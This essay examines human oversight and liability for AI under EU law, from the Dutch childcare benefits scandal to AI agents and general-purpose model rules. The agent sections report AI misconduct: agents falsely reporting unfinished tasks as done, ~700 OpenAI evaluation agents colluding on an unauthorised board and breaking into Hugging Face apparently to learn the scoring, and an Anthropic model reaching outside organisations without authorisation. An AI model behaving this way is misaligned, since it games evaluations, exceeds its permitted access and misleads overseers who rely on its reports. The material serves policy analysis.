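From the mid-2000s until 2019, the Dutch tax authority wrongly pursued tens of thousands of parents who received childcare benefits. Many had to repay tens of thousands of euros over minor errors or a missing document, and some lost their homes. Parents with foreign backgrounds were especially likely to be affected. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

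Amnesty International's 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines* describes a self-learning model, in use from 2013, that scored Dutch childcare benefit applications for the risk of error or fraud. Not having Dutch nationality raised the score. A civil servant then reviewed the applications with the highest scores, but received no information about why the model had flagged them, and so could not tell whether the reason was a family's paperwork or its nationality.

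Software was only part of the problem. Officials themselves also chose groups to investigate, such as all the parents who used a particular childminding agency. The authority applied an all-or-nothing rule, under which a small mistake could cost a family its whole year's benefit. The highest administrative court accepted that rule until October 2019, so a caseworker who recognised an honest mistake might still have felt bound to demand all the money back.

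In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a senior lawyer at the authority, advised in a memo that it had acted wrongfully and should compensate a group of parents. Her superiors did not follow the advice. She had the competence that oversight rules require, but no power to stop what was happening.

The scandal involved violations of several rights. The Dutch data protection authority found that the tax authority had processed data on parents' nationality in an unlawful and discriminatory way. Parents also struggled to defend themselves because officials often withheld parts of their files or did not tell them what they had done wrong.

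A human in the loop would therefore have changed little, since there already was one. Effective control would have required at least the following:

- The developers would have left nationality out of the model and tested whether other data stood in for it.
- Reviewers would have seen the reasons for each flag, and payments would have continued until someone had established a breach.
- Caseworkers would have had legal power to recover only the amount actually overpaid.
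- Someone independent would have compared results by nationality and had the power to suspend the model.
- Parents would have received reasons, their full file and a quick hearing.

A developer could have delivered the first item and helped with the second and fourth. The others depended on managers, lawmakers and judges.

### When human control and human rights conflict

Human control can itself produce discrimination. Suppose a hiring tool shortlists 100 men and 100 women from equally large and equally qualified groups, and a recruiter then removes 5 men and 20 women. Each removal may look reasonable by itself, but the final list has 95 men and 80 women. The AI Act requires that the recruiter be able to override the tool, but without that power, the 20 women would have stayed on the list.

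An employer could record when a reviewer overrides its AI hiring system and compare her overrides by applicants' gender. But Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that someone protecting job applicants' rights has to apply discrimination law, not the provider's statistical measure of fairness. Because that law depends heavily on context, it may be unclear which overrides were wrong. If the gap is large, the employer should ask for her reasons rather than automatically cancel her decisions.

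The conflict between bias checks and data protection also arises at Jobindex, which hides candidates' names, photographs and gender from recruiters and in 2021 stopped asking new candidates for their gender. These measures made it harder for recruiters to discriminate, but they also made it harder for researchers to detect discrimination. Kaya and Bogers had to infer many candidates' gender from their first names. A company could keep such data where only auditors can see it, though candidates would still have to trust the company with it.

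People who oversee AI systems have privacy rights too. To check whether reviewers read the files, an employer can log which documents they open and how long they spend on each. These logs also record how fast each reviewer works, so the employer could use them to punish careful reviewers for being slow. Under the Strasbourg court's reasoning in *Bărbulescu*, the employer should consider whether a less intrusive method would work. It might be enough to plant a few known errors and report results only for the team.

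Users may also object to human oversight because grading a chatbot's answers means seeing what people have asked it. McClune writes that OpenAI has hundreds of contractors doing this. Such checks can reveal harmful behaviour, but someone who asks a chatbot about an illness may not want a stranger to read the conversation. Developers can reduce the intrusion by removing identifying details and reviewing only a small sample of conversations, plus any in which a user reports a problem. They cannot eliminate it, because a reviewer has to see enough to judge the answer.

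Finally, human intervention can put the right to life at greater risk than following an automatic system would. On 1 July 2002, two aircraft were on a collision course over Überlingen, in southern Germany. One crew received an automatic instruction to climb and the other to descend. An air traffic controller, unaware of this, had told the first crew to descend, and they obeyed him. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

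Cases like this justify limiting human intervention where harm is seconds away and there is strong evidence that the system is more reliable, but they don't justify leaving people out of slower decisions. A controller who disagrees with a collision warning has no time to investigate, whereas a benefits office can keep paying a claimant while it looks into a disagreement with its system.

### A human decision or the better decision?

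In a 2020 article, *A Right to a Human Decision*, the legal scholar Aziz Huq considered why anyone should have a right to be judged by an official if software makes fewer mistakes. He found the case for such a right weak and suggested that a right to a "well-calibrated" machine decision would serve people better.

The argument against requiring human control is strongest where everybody agrees on what counts as a mistake. If software missed 20 cancers in 1,000 scans and doctors missed 30, a rule that doctors must decide would leave 10 more people undiagnosed. Those patients could reasonably care more about their health than about who reads the scan.

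But people want more from a decision than accuracy. *Better together?*, an article on oversight under the AI Act, links fairness to accountability and empathy as well as to non-discrimination. A claimant may need to explain something that no form covers, such as a violent partner who controls the household's bank account. The HIIG, a research institute in Berlin, found in a case study of lending that human judgement was indispensable, particularly in ambiguous cases. Officials can also recognise when software has applied a rule correctly but the result is unjust.

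It may also be hard to tell which decision is better. Accuracy is hard to measure in hiring, and people disagree about what makes a criminal sentence fair or a parent good. Without an agreed measure, a claim that software decides better partly reflects what its developer chose to measure. Consistency also has a drawback. A woman rejected by one prejudiced recruiter can apply elsewhere, but if every employer uses the same tool, a flaw in it may exclude her everywhere.

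However, a human decision does not guarantee empathy or a hearing. A caseworker with three minutes per file has little time for either. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that debates about oversight focus too much on the operator and too little on whether the person being judged can understand, question and reshape the decision.

This suggests letting software decide first where it is demonstrably better, and giving people a right to challenge the result before a human. Suppose an office makes 10,000 decisions, of which caseworkers would get 5% wrong and software 3%. Using software reduces the mistakes from 500 to 300. If half of the 300 people appeal and caseworkers correct 80% of those cases, 180 mistakes remain. If only one in ten appeals, 276 remain. (The figures are invented, and leave out correct decisions that an appeal might wrongly reverse.)

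Appeals work well only if people know about them and can use them. Poor, ill or frightened claimants are often the least likely to appeal, and a hearing six months later does not help someone evicted in the second month. When a decision would take away someone's income, liberty or child, a person should review the case before the decision takes effect, even if that is slower. A quick appeal is probably enough for a decision about a phone contract.

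Neither a right to a human decision nor a right to the better decision would have been enough in the Netherlands. Officials could have told parents who demanded a human decision that they had already received one. A right to the better decision would have been hard to enforce without the records needed to show that the official decision was wrong. Parents needed access to those records and an independent person who would listen and could restore their payments.

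## Can developers keep AI agents and general-purpose models under human control?

An AI agent pursues a goal over many steps with little human input, using tools such as email, databases and payment systems. It can act on its own, whereas a fraud score has no effect until a person or another program uses it. Most new agents run on a general-purpose model, such as a large language model, whose developer has separate duties under the AI Act.

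### What agents change

Suppose the benefits office gives its backlog to 40 agents, which request documents, write to landlords and employers, and close files. Each agent acts once every five seconds, so together they take 480 actions a minute. If a supervisor needs ten minutes to notice a fault and stop them, they take 4,800 actions in the meantime. If 1% of these cannot be undone, the office is left with 48 irreversible actions. One might be a letter telling a landlord that his tenant is under investigation for fraud. The office can apologise, but the landlord still knows. (All these figures are invented.)

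Small error rates also compound over long chains of actions. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will complete a 100-step task without a mistake only 37% of the time. Someone who checks only the letter the agent writes at the end may not see that it misread a bank statement 80 steps earlier.

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, describe an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. Claude found suppliers and stocked drinks employees wanted. It also sold metal cubes below cost, gave discounts to people who asked, and lost money. An improved version did much better at Anthropic but lost over $1,000 at the Wall Street Journal, where it gave away a games console. No single output explained the losses, so a supervisor would have had to follow the whole course of business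 to understand them.

When several agents work together, a violation may not show up in any one agent's work. Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, imagines a company that allows one agent to read confidential information about a deal and another to send messages to traders. The company has a serious problem if the information passes from the first agent to the second. Similarly, in the benefits office, one agent might read a claimant's medical file while another writes to her employer.

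### Does Article 14 work for agents?

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that Article 14, the AI Act's rule on human oversight, depends on two assumptions that often fail for agents: that people can follow a system's behaviour in real time, and that they can halt or reverse what it does. Agents may work too fast for anyone to follow, and people only partly understand how agents reach decisions. An emergency shutdown triggered by certain events will work only if somebody foresaw those events. Reversal requires a safe earlier state to return to, which may not exist after an agent has sent a letter or moved money. Close supervision is also expensive and removes much of the reason for using an agent.

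The argument is stronger about reversing actions than about stopping them. A supervisor who notices a problem in time can press a stop button for a reason nobody predicted, whereas a developer must choose automatic triggers in advance. A developer can also make the agent wait for approval before it does anything irreversible. In the benefits office, 288 actions an hour would need approval, and five people could review them at a minute each. Reviewing all 28,800 actions would take 480 people. But the developer must know beforehand which actions are irreversible, and an agent with many tools may find harmful combinations of steps that look harmless one at a time.

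Gardhouse and colleagues also find gaps in how the Act divides duties between companies. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, but it is unclear whether this includes setting up a complex monitoring system that the provider specifies. The provider may know too little about the underlying model to explain the agent's behaviour, because the Act does not require the model's developer to share enough detail.

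Article 14 applies to an agent only if it counts as high-risk. The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms of service. This would cover agents that can do almost any office work, which might otherwise have fallen outside the category because they have no single intended use. A disclaimer is not enough if the provider's other materials show that people could foreseeably use the agent for a high-risk purpose, such as ranking job applicants.

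An employer may be unable to prove that someone could have stopped an AI agent. A basic log records what the agent did, when, and whether it had permission, but Janssen points out that it does not show whether a person had the authority and enough time to intervene. The log would also need to record who held that authority at the time of each action and how long they had to act. He calls such a record necessary but not sufficient, since it can still be false and a supervisor can still ignore it. He has planned an experiment to test whether experts reach better findings from such records, but has not reported results.

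### Setting the terms in advance

Anticipatory oversight, which Baum and colleagues proposed in September 2026, moves much of the supervisor's work to the periods before and after the agent acts. Their example is an agent that handles a research leader's email, answering dozens of messages an hour. The proposal has three stages, which she repeats:

1. **Specification.** She writes down what the agent is for, what it may and may not do, which values should guide it when the rules run out, and when it must hand a matter back to her. Software can help her try out these instructions in a simulation first.
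2. **Runtime.** The agent works within those terms. Technical barriers limit its access to tools and data even if it misreads the instructions, and uncertainty, novelty or high stakes can trigger a handover.
3. **Inspection.** She reviews what the agent did over a day or a week, looks for patterns, hears from people it affected, and revises the instructions.

The third stage catches problems that nobody would see in a single action. The agent might have a good reason for declining each meeting, such as a full diary, and still turn away mostly students, because they tend to ask at short notice. The research leader may realise only when she sees this pattern that she never told the agent how much supervising students matters to her.

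Developers would have to build agents that can take in reasons and exceptions as well as fixed rules. They would have to keep records that people can read, since a million machine-readable explanations would be useless to a person. They would also have to make changed instructions take effect quickly and reliably, without retraining the whole model.

Baum and colleagues consider this compatible with Article 14. Readable records would help the overseer monitor the agent, and she would use the handover conditions to decide when to override or stop it. The provider would supply these features, while the deployer would write the instructions and carry out the inspections. Baum and colleagues agree with Gardhouse that people cannot usefully watch every action. They disagree mainly on whether Article 14 as it stands can accommodate another form of oversight.

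The proposal covers one person supervising one or more agents, but not several people sharing the job or agents negotiating with each other, a serious gap that the paper acknowledges. It also requires a lot from the supervisor, and a company could treat the paperwork as a formality. Inspection depends on the quality of the records. The paper cites a study of deployed agents in which some agents reported finishing tasks they had not finished, so a supervisor should not rely on an agent's own account.

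They argue that if effective oversight of a high-risk agent requires this arrangement and current technology cannot provide it, the deployer should wait to use the agent. They think today's agents probably fall short, but they leave open whether using one anyway would break the law, because Article 14's requirements depend on the risk and context.

### What the developers of general-purpose models must do

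Article 53 of the AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose models, whether or not anyone builds an agent on them. Providers must document the model, give companies that build on it the information they need, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of free, open-source models are exempt from some of these duties.

Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable models, whose harms could spread widely across the EU. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Providers of these models must test them (including with deliberate attacks), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and intrusion. These duties began to apply in August 2025.

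The European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice in July 2025 that explains how to comply with the Act. The Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral AI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. These companies must still obey the Act and show in some other way that they do.

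The Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, reproduced on a Future of Life Institute page, requires signatories to always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The Code defines loss of control as people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". This requirement is closer to the campaigners' demand than Article 14 is, because it concerns the model itself rather than a particular use.

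Before releasing a model, a signatory must:

- set measurable levels of risk and justify which ones it considers acceptable, with a margin for error
- test what the model can do, including with tools and without some of its safeguards
- bring in independent evaluators, with limited exceptions
- send the AI Office, the Commission department that enforces these rules, a report explaining why it is going ahead

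If the risks are unacceptable, the signatory must not proceed with developing, releasing or using the model until it has reduced them. But the signatory defines "acceptable" and chooses most of the safeguards. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the Code offers little concrete guidance on keeping agents under control and does not discuss model-level emergency stops. A signatory can therefore assess the risk of losing control thoroughly without having a good way to prevent it.

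Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, makes control harder still, because anyone can then run a copy and the developer cannot recall it. The Code suggests withholding the weights at first as a possible safeguard but does not require it.

Signatories have weaker duties on fundamental rights than on loss of control. They must consider risks to privacy, free expression and non-discrimination, but need to treat them as systemic only if they are specific to the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. The risk that a model marks down women's CVs may not qualify, because older and weaker models do the same. The model's developer could leave the problem to the firm that builds a hiring tool on it, although Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the developer may be best placed to fix it.

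The reporting deadlines follow a similar order. A signatory has two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. Discrimination takes time to establish, which partly justifies the longer deadline, but the people affected may lose jobs or benefits in the meantime.

### The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

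In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 joined the attack, and they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

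The break-in exposes a problem with defining uninterrupted control as the power to step in. Even with a working stop button, OpenAI's staff could not have controlled agents whose activities they did not know about. According to Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, security experts found that the team had seen unusual communication during tests in May but let the training continue. If so, someone who noticed the activity also needed to recognise the danger and be willing to interrupt expensive work.

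Hugging Face had no say in the evaluation and could not switch off OpenAI's agents. A duty of human control therefore has to protect outsiders as well as the developer's customers, and it has to begin before a product goes on sale. Article 14 covers high-risk systems while they are in use, so it would not have helped here. The European Parliament's 2020 draft law would have applied to development too.

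Anticipatory oversight might have helped, since it includes limits on what agents can access and conditions for calling in a person. But the incident involved hundreds of agents working together, a case Baum and colleagues leave for later research.

It is uncertain whether the Act's duties for models applied. Huxiu argues that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which leaves out research and development before release, may exempt models being tested internally, however dangerous they are. But the Code, citing the Act's preamble, describes managing systemic risk as a task for the model's whole lifecycle, including development before release. OpenAI has signed the Code, but a voluntary code cannot extend the Act to a model that the Act does not cover, so the Commission would still need to establish that the definition includes models being tested internally.

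### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, after the break-in. Stan reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) that the Office can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Huxiu reports more than 30 recipients, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time" for providers to get their advanced models under control. He added that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases, according to Cornelißen's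 *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

In October, Euronews published *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the report, *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office had asked OpenAI about the break-in at Hugging Face, and Anthropic about a model that gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reported that lawyers disagreed about whether the Act covers such incidents.

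These are requests for information, not findings that either company broke the law. They are useful because a regulator cannot judge whether companies' safeguards work if it depends on what the companies choose to publish. The threat of a recall is less relevant to incidents in testing, because a recall could remove a model from the European market, but a developer in California might keep testing it at home.

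The AI Office may also lack the staff for the job. It had 125 employees in late 2025, spread across six units, several of which do not enforce the Act. The independent experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter wanted 100 people in the AI safety unit alone. Gardhouse and colleagues compare the Office with METR, which employs about 30 people, mostly to study the risks of agents built on the most advanced models, whereas the Office has to supervise a much wider range of risks and companies.

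### Should people ever hand over the decisions?

In November 2026, the leaders of several AI companies argued about whether people should ever give decision-making power to superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Axios reported on 25 November that some Anthropic employees think humanity will give AI this power, and in many cases should. It also cited earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about turning life-critical decisions over to AI.

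Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued for keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic. Anthropic replied that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Amodei told critics it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will, according to Newsweek. He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and distinguished AI governing society from AI completing a task such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

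Amodei's distinction makes sense for a single car but is harder to maintain when one system performs a task for everybody. Each decision in the benefits office is a task, but whoever makes all 12,000 a day largely determines how the city's welfare policy works. Wang and Altman's position is also less definite than it sounds, since keeping humans in charge could mean approving each decision or only being able to change the system later. OpenAI's July incident showed that a company can support human control without having achieved it.

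In October, a month before the dispute, Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, stated the Commission's position at a summit in Dublin. She said that "AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control", Bot Mutiny reports. She was talking about enforcing the AI Act, not about superintelligence. The Act contains no general ban on giving power to AI.

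The Parliamentary Assembly's 2017 recommendation would let people give power to a machine as long as they could take it back. That condition would be much harder to meet with superintelligent AI than with a system used in a benefits office. People would need to recognise when the AI was making bad decisions, even if they could not follow its reasoning, and it would have to comply when overruled. People would also need to keep enough expertise to govern without it.

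## Who is liable when a developer's system violates someone's rights?

A job applicant who suspects that hiring software discriminated against her can usually get compensation only from the employer. The software's developer mostly answers to regulators, and any fine it pays goes to the state.

In *AI liability in Europe*, Botero Arcila asks who should pay when a system violates someone's rights: the developer, the company that bought the software, or the employer of the human resources professional who supervised it. She argues that risk regulation, which mainly tries to prevent harm, is rarely the best answer by itself.

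Suppose a private employer uses the ranking tool from the earlier example, which marks down gaps in work history, and rejects an applicant who took four years off to raise her children.

### Asking for an explanation

A rejected job applicant should probably start with data protection law, which already applies. Under the GDPR, she can ask the employer for a copy of the data it holds about her, including any score, and the employer normally has a month to reply. If software alone rejected her, she can also ask for meaningful information about how it produced that result.

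The employer may reply that a recruiter made the decision. The applicant may then need Article 86 of the AI Act. The European Commission's *Article 86* page sets out a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers significant decisions based on the output of most systems listed in Annex III, if the person affected believes the decision has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, notes that the right applies only where the GDPR does not already provide an explanation. An employer that adds a recruiter may therefore avoid the GDPR's duty to explain, but it still has a duty to explain under Article 86.

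Only the employer, as the deployer, has to give her the explanation. The employer might tell her that the tool ranked her 340th out of 800 because of the gap, and that the recruiter read only the top 128 applications. She would then know why she was rejected, but not whether the tool marked down men with similar gaps, because Article 86 gives her no right to figures about other applicants.

The article will not cover hiring tools until December 2027. In the Digital Omnibus, the European Union kept the exemption for older tools. That exemption covers deployers as well as providers, so an employer that keeps using an older tool may never owe her this explanation.

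### Complaining to a regulator

The applicant can also complain about the developer to the market surveillance authority under Article 85, for example because it never checked its training data for bias. She does not have to show that the breach harmed her personally. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* notes that organisations can complain too, so a trade union could do it for her.

The authority must take her complaint into account in its work, but Article 85 does not entitle her to a decision. Data protection law is stronger because it lets her go to court if a data protection authority ignores her complaint for three months.

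The complaint would normally go to a national authority. If the same company built both the hiring tool and its underlying language model, the AI Office supervises that company instead. The Office can use its powers after a complaint without first opening a formal investigation.

An equality body could help the applicant get evidence. Under Article 77, it can obtain the developer's documents through the market surveillance authority and, if they are not enough to show whether the tool discriminates, ask the authority to organise technical tests. This is probably more useful than anything the applicant can demand herself, although the equality body must respect trade secrets and may be unable to show her everything it finds.

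The maximum fines below come from Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, which reproduces the amended articles. The higher of the two figures applies to large companies and the lower to small and medium-sized ones. The last column assumes a small firm with a worldwide turnover of €2 million.

| Breach | Two possible limits | Limit for the small firm |
|---|---|---|
| Selling or using a banned feature, such as emotion recognition in job interviews | €35 million or 7% of turnover | €140,000 |
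| Breaking a provider's or deployer's main duties, such as checking training data | €15 million or 3% of turnover | €60,000 |
| Giving an authority false or misleading information | €7.5 million or 1% of turnover | €20,000 |

Authorities can already fine companies for banned features, but the high-risk duties will not bind this developer until December 2027 at the earliest. When authorities set a fine, they must consider what the company did to reduce the harm to the people affected. This gives a developer some reason to compensate applicants voluntarily.

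The 3% fine does not apply to the duty to explain a decision, so each country must decide how to punish an employer that refuses to explain one. National law also determines how far authorities can fine public bodies, so a public hospital might face a smaller fine than a private one, or none.

### Claiming against the employer

Discrimination law gives the applicant her best chance of compensation. EU directives already ban discrimination in recruitment, and she doesn't have to prove intent. Marking down career gaps could be indirect sex discrimination, which the employer would have to justify.

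If a job applicant can establish facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove that it did not discriminate, but those facts are hard to find. A German company twice rejected Galina Meister, a Russian-born software developer, without an interview or an explanation. In 2012 the Court of Justice held that she had no right to know whether the company had hired someone else. The company's refusal to give her any information could count in her favour, but she still lost in the German courts.

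If an equality body found that an employer's hiring tool shortlisted 20% of men and 12% of equally qualified women, a court might well require the employer to justify the gap. But the evidence may arrive too late. In Germany, for example, rejected applicants have traditionally had two months to claim discrimination, while an employer can take up to three months to answer a complicated request for data.

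The amount a job applicant can win for discrimination depends mainly on national law. In Germany, an applicant who would not have got the job even without discrimination can receive at most three months' salary for non-financial harm.

She can also claim compensation under the GDPR if a breach of data protection law harmed her. In September 2025 the Court of Justice ruled on a case in which a German bank had revealed a job applicant's salary negotiations to the wrong person. It held that feelings such as fear or annoyance can count as damage, but the applicant has to prove them and show that the breach caused them.

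### Claiming against the developer

A job applicant has no contract with the developer whose software sets an employer's selection criteria, and the developer is not her prospective employer. But EU employment discrimination law covers selection criteria and does not expressly limit liability to employers, so she could argue that it binds the developer too. The Court of Justice does not appear to have ruled on this.

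An American case has tested a similar argument. Derek Mobley sued Workday, a software company, alleging that he had applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used its platform and got none of them. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let him proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. She did not decide whether Workday's software had discriminated.

Under the GDPR, a developer that controls applicants' data, as SCHUFA controlled borrowers' data, can be liable in its own right. A developer that processes the data only for the employer is liable if it breaks the rules for processors or ignores the employer's lawful instructions. A biased ranking does not by itself prove that it did either.

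Product liability law is stricter on developers because the injured person doesn't have to prove fault. The new Product Liability Directive covers software, and EU countries must adopt it by 9 December 2026. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*, a correction to the original text means the directive applies to products marketed after 8 December. Older products stay under the old rules, though Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns that a substantial modification or update may bring them under the new ones.

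The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) compensates people for a violation of their rights only if it causes death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, or the loss or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. Its preamble states that discrimination, breaches of privacy and purely financial losses do not trigger liability by themselves. The applicant therefore cannot use the directive to recover the salary she missed. If the rejection made her clinically depressed, she could try to claim for the illness, but she would have to show that the tool was defective because it was unsafe and that the defect caused her depression.

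A patient whose AI-controlled insulin pump gives him the wrong dose is in a much better position. He can sue the pump's manufacturer, and possibly the company that developed its software. If he has a plausible case, a court can order them to disclose evidence and presume the pump was defective if they refuse. Covington (2025) expects the directive to lead to more claims.

The applicant's options compare as follows.

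| Route | Who has to answer | What she could get | When it applies to a hiring tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR request | Whoever controls her data, usually the employer | Her data, and an explanation if the decision was solely automated | Now |
| Explanation under Article 86 | Employer | The tool's role and the main elements of the decision | December 2027, with an exemption for many older tools |
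| Complaint under Article 85 | Employer or developer | Possible investigation and fine, but no compensation | Now for banned features; December 2027 for high-risk duties |
| Discrimination claim | Usually the employer | Compensation | Now |
| GDPR claim | Employer, and sometimes the developer | Compensation for harm from a data protection breach | Now |
| Product liability claim | Developer | Compensation for injury, but not for discrimination itself | If the product goes on sale after 8 December 2026 |

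### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive, which would have made a job applicant's claim against a developer easier to prove. The proposal covered fault-based claims under national law, and the Commission used discrimination in hiring as an example when presenting it.

The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about a high-risk system. The applicant would have needed a plausible claim, and would first have had to make a reasonable attempt to get the evidence from the developer. If the developer disobeyed the order, the court would have presumed that the developer had breached its duty of care.

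It would also have been easier for her to link the developer's fault to her rejection. She would have had to prove the fault, show that it was reasonably likely to have influenced the ranking, and prove that the ranking had harmed her. The court would then generally have presumed that the fault caused the ranking, unless the developer proved otherwise. Relevant faults for providers of high-risk systems included poor training data and a design that did not allow effective human oversight.

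Suppose the developer never checked its data for bias. Without the directive, the applicant may have to prove that a check would have changed the tool and that the changed tool would have ranked her higher. She can hardly do that without access to the model. The directive would have required the developer to explain why the missing check made no difference. But she would still have needed a national law entitling her to compensation from the developer.

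On 11 February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not expect an agreement. The Commission was also cutting back regulation to make European companies more competitive. Kosma Złotowski, a Polish conservative who worked on the file for Parliament's internal market committee, had called the directive premature and unnecessary. Technology industry groups argued that the AI Act and the new product liability rules were enough.

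Axel Voss, who was steering the directive through Parliament, called its withdrawal a strategic mistake. He had argued for narrower duties of human control in 2020, so not all of the directive's supporters generally wanted stricter rules. Consumer and digital rights groups also asked the Commission for new liability rules.

The opponents were largely right about physical injuries, where the Product Liability Directive gives injured people more help than the withdrawn proposal would have, but wrong about discrimination, which the directive doesn't cover. The AI Act's preamble states that existing law already provides effective remedies (European Commission, *Recital 170*), which is more convincing for claims against employers than against developers. Chambers' *The EU's Approach to AI Liability* notes that national law still mostly governs liability, so the applicant's chances may depend on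 where she lives.

### When the overseer takes the blame

Companies can also blame the person whose job was to supervise the system. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compared human operators to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. She argued that when an automated system fails, the operator can take the blame, which protects the technology's reputation even if the operator had little control over what happened.

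JOLT Digest, a Harvard law publication, gives the example of a fatal crash in Tempe involving an Uber self-driving car. Uber settled with the victim's family, and prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging the company. The safety driver was charged, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She had been watching television and bore some responsibility, but Uber had given her the job of monitoring a self-driving car, which people do badly.

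In the hiring example, the blame might fall on a recruiter who had an hour to check 800 rankings. The employer would normally still have to compensate the applicant, but it could discipline the recruiter and keep using the tool.

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) also warns against making overseers scapegoats for failures they could not control. It argues that the law should consider how effective each oversight arrangement is when assigning responsibility. In *Accountable AI*, Constantino (2025) would require the developer to build a system that people can control and the deployer to actually supervise it. He warns that companies could avoid responsibility by portraying AI as fully autonomous, an excuse that the Parliamentary Assembly rejected in 2017.

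Marnie Morella Silva Urdaneta, a legal scholar at the Universidad Central del Este, proposes a way for courts to decide whether an overseer had real control. Her October 2026 paper compares fault-based liability in Spain and France. Legal Theory Blog's *Silva Urdaneta on Effective Human Oversight and Fault-Based Civil Liability* (2026) lists her four conditions, which could apply to the recruiter like this:

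- **Access to relevant information.** The recruiter can see the application and the main reasons for its ranking.
- **Functional understanding.** She knows what the score means and when the tool is likely to be wrong, though she needn't understand its code.
- **A real possibility of contradiction.** She has the time and freedom to disagree with the tool.
- **Effective power to intervene.** When she disagrees, she can change the outcome.

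Silva Urdaneta also asks whether the recruiter used the control she had. If the recruiter met all four conditions but never opened the file, she may have been careless. If she lacked control, liability does not automatically pass to the employer or the developer, because a court has to determine who controlled the conditions that mattered. The employer would be the obvious candidate if it gave her too little time, and the developer if its software hid the reasons for each ranking. Logs can help to prove this, but Silva Urdaneta does not treat them as a fifth condition.

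The applicant must also show that poor oversight caused her loss. She may not be able to prove that a careful recruiter would have hired her, but some courts award compensation for a lost chance. If proper review would have given her a 20% chance of a job, and not getting the job cost her €30,000, she might receive €6,000. A breach of the AI Act's oversight rules could help show that a company was careless, but Silva Urdaneta doesn't think it should create liability by itself.

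Her test would stop a court from treating the recruiter's signature as proof of control. But the applicant would still have to find evidence of what happened inside two companies.

### Can contract penalties make oversight more reliable?

Employers may need protection too. A recruitment agency might use AI to screen applicants and charge employers extra for skilled reviewers who can catch the AI's mistakes. An employer cannot easily tell whether the reviewers can do this, especially while the AI is working well.

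In *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, Bauer (2026) models whether a contract penalty could help. An agency with good reviewers could afford to promise a large payment if its work failed, because it would rarely have to pay, while the same promise would be expensive for an agency without good reviewers.

The penalty must be larger than the employer's loss, because the employer will be unable to prove some failures. Let *p* be the share of failures it could prove if the AI and the people checking its work relied on different models. Let *s* be the proportion by which a shared model reduces that figure, since both may make the same mistakes. The penalty must then be at least

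1 / (*p* × (1 − *s*))

times the loss. If *p* is 80% and *s* is 40%, the employer can prove 48% of failures and the penalty must be about 2.1 times the loss.

A court might not enforce a penalty of that size. Since 2015, English courts have asked whether a penalty is out of all proportion to a legitimate interest of the party it protects. Bauer assumes that a court will recognise an interest in keeping skilled reviewers only if the penalties people expect courts to enforce would distinguish good suppliers from bad ones. Otherwise, the court awards only the actual loss. He also assumes that suppliers write the largest penalty the law might allow into their contracts, and that failures are easier to prove in some cases than in others.

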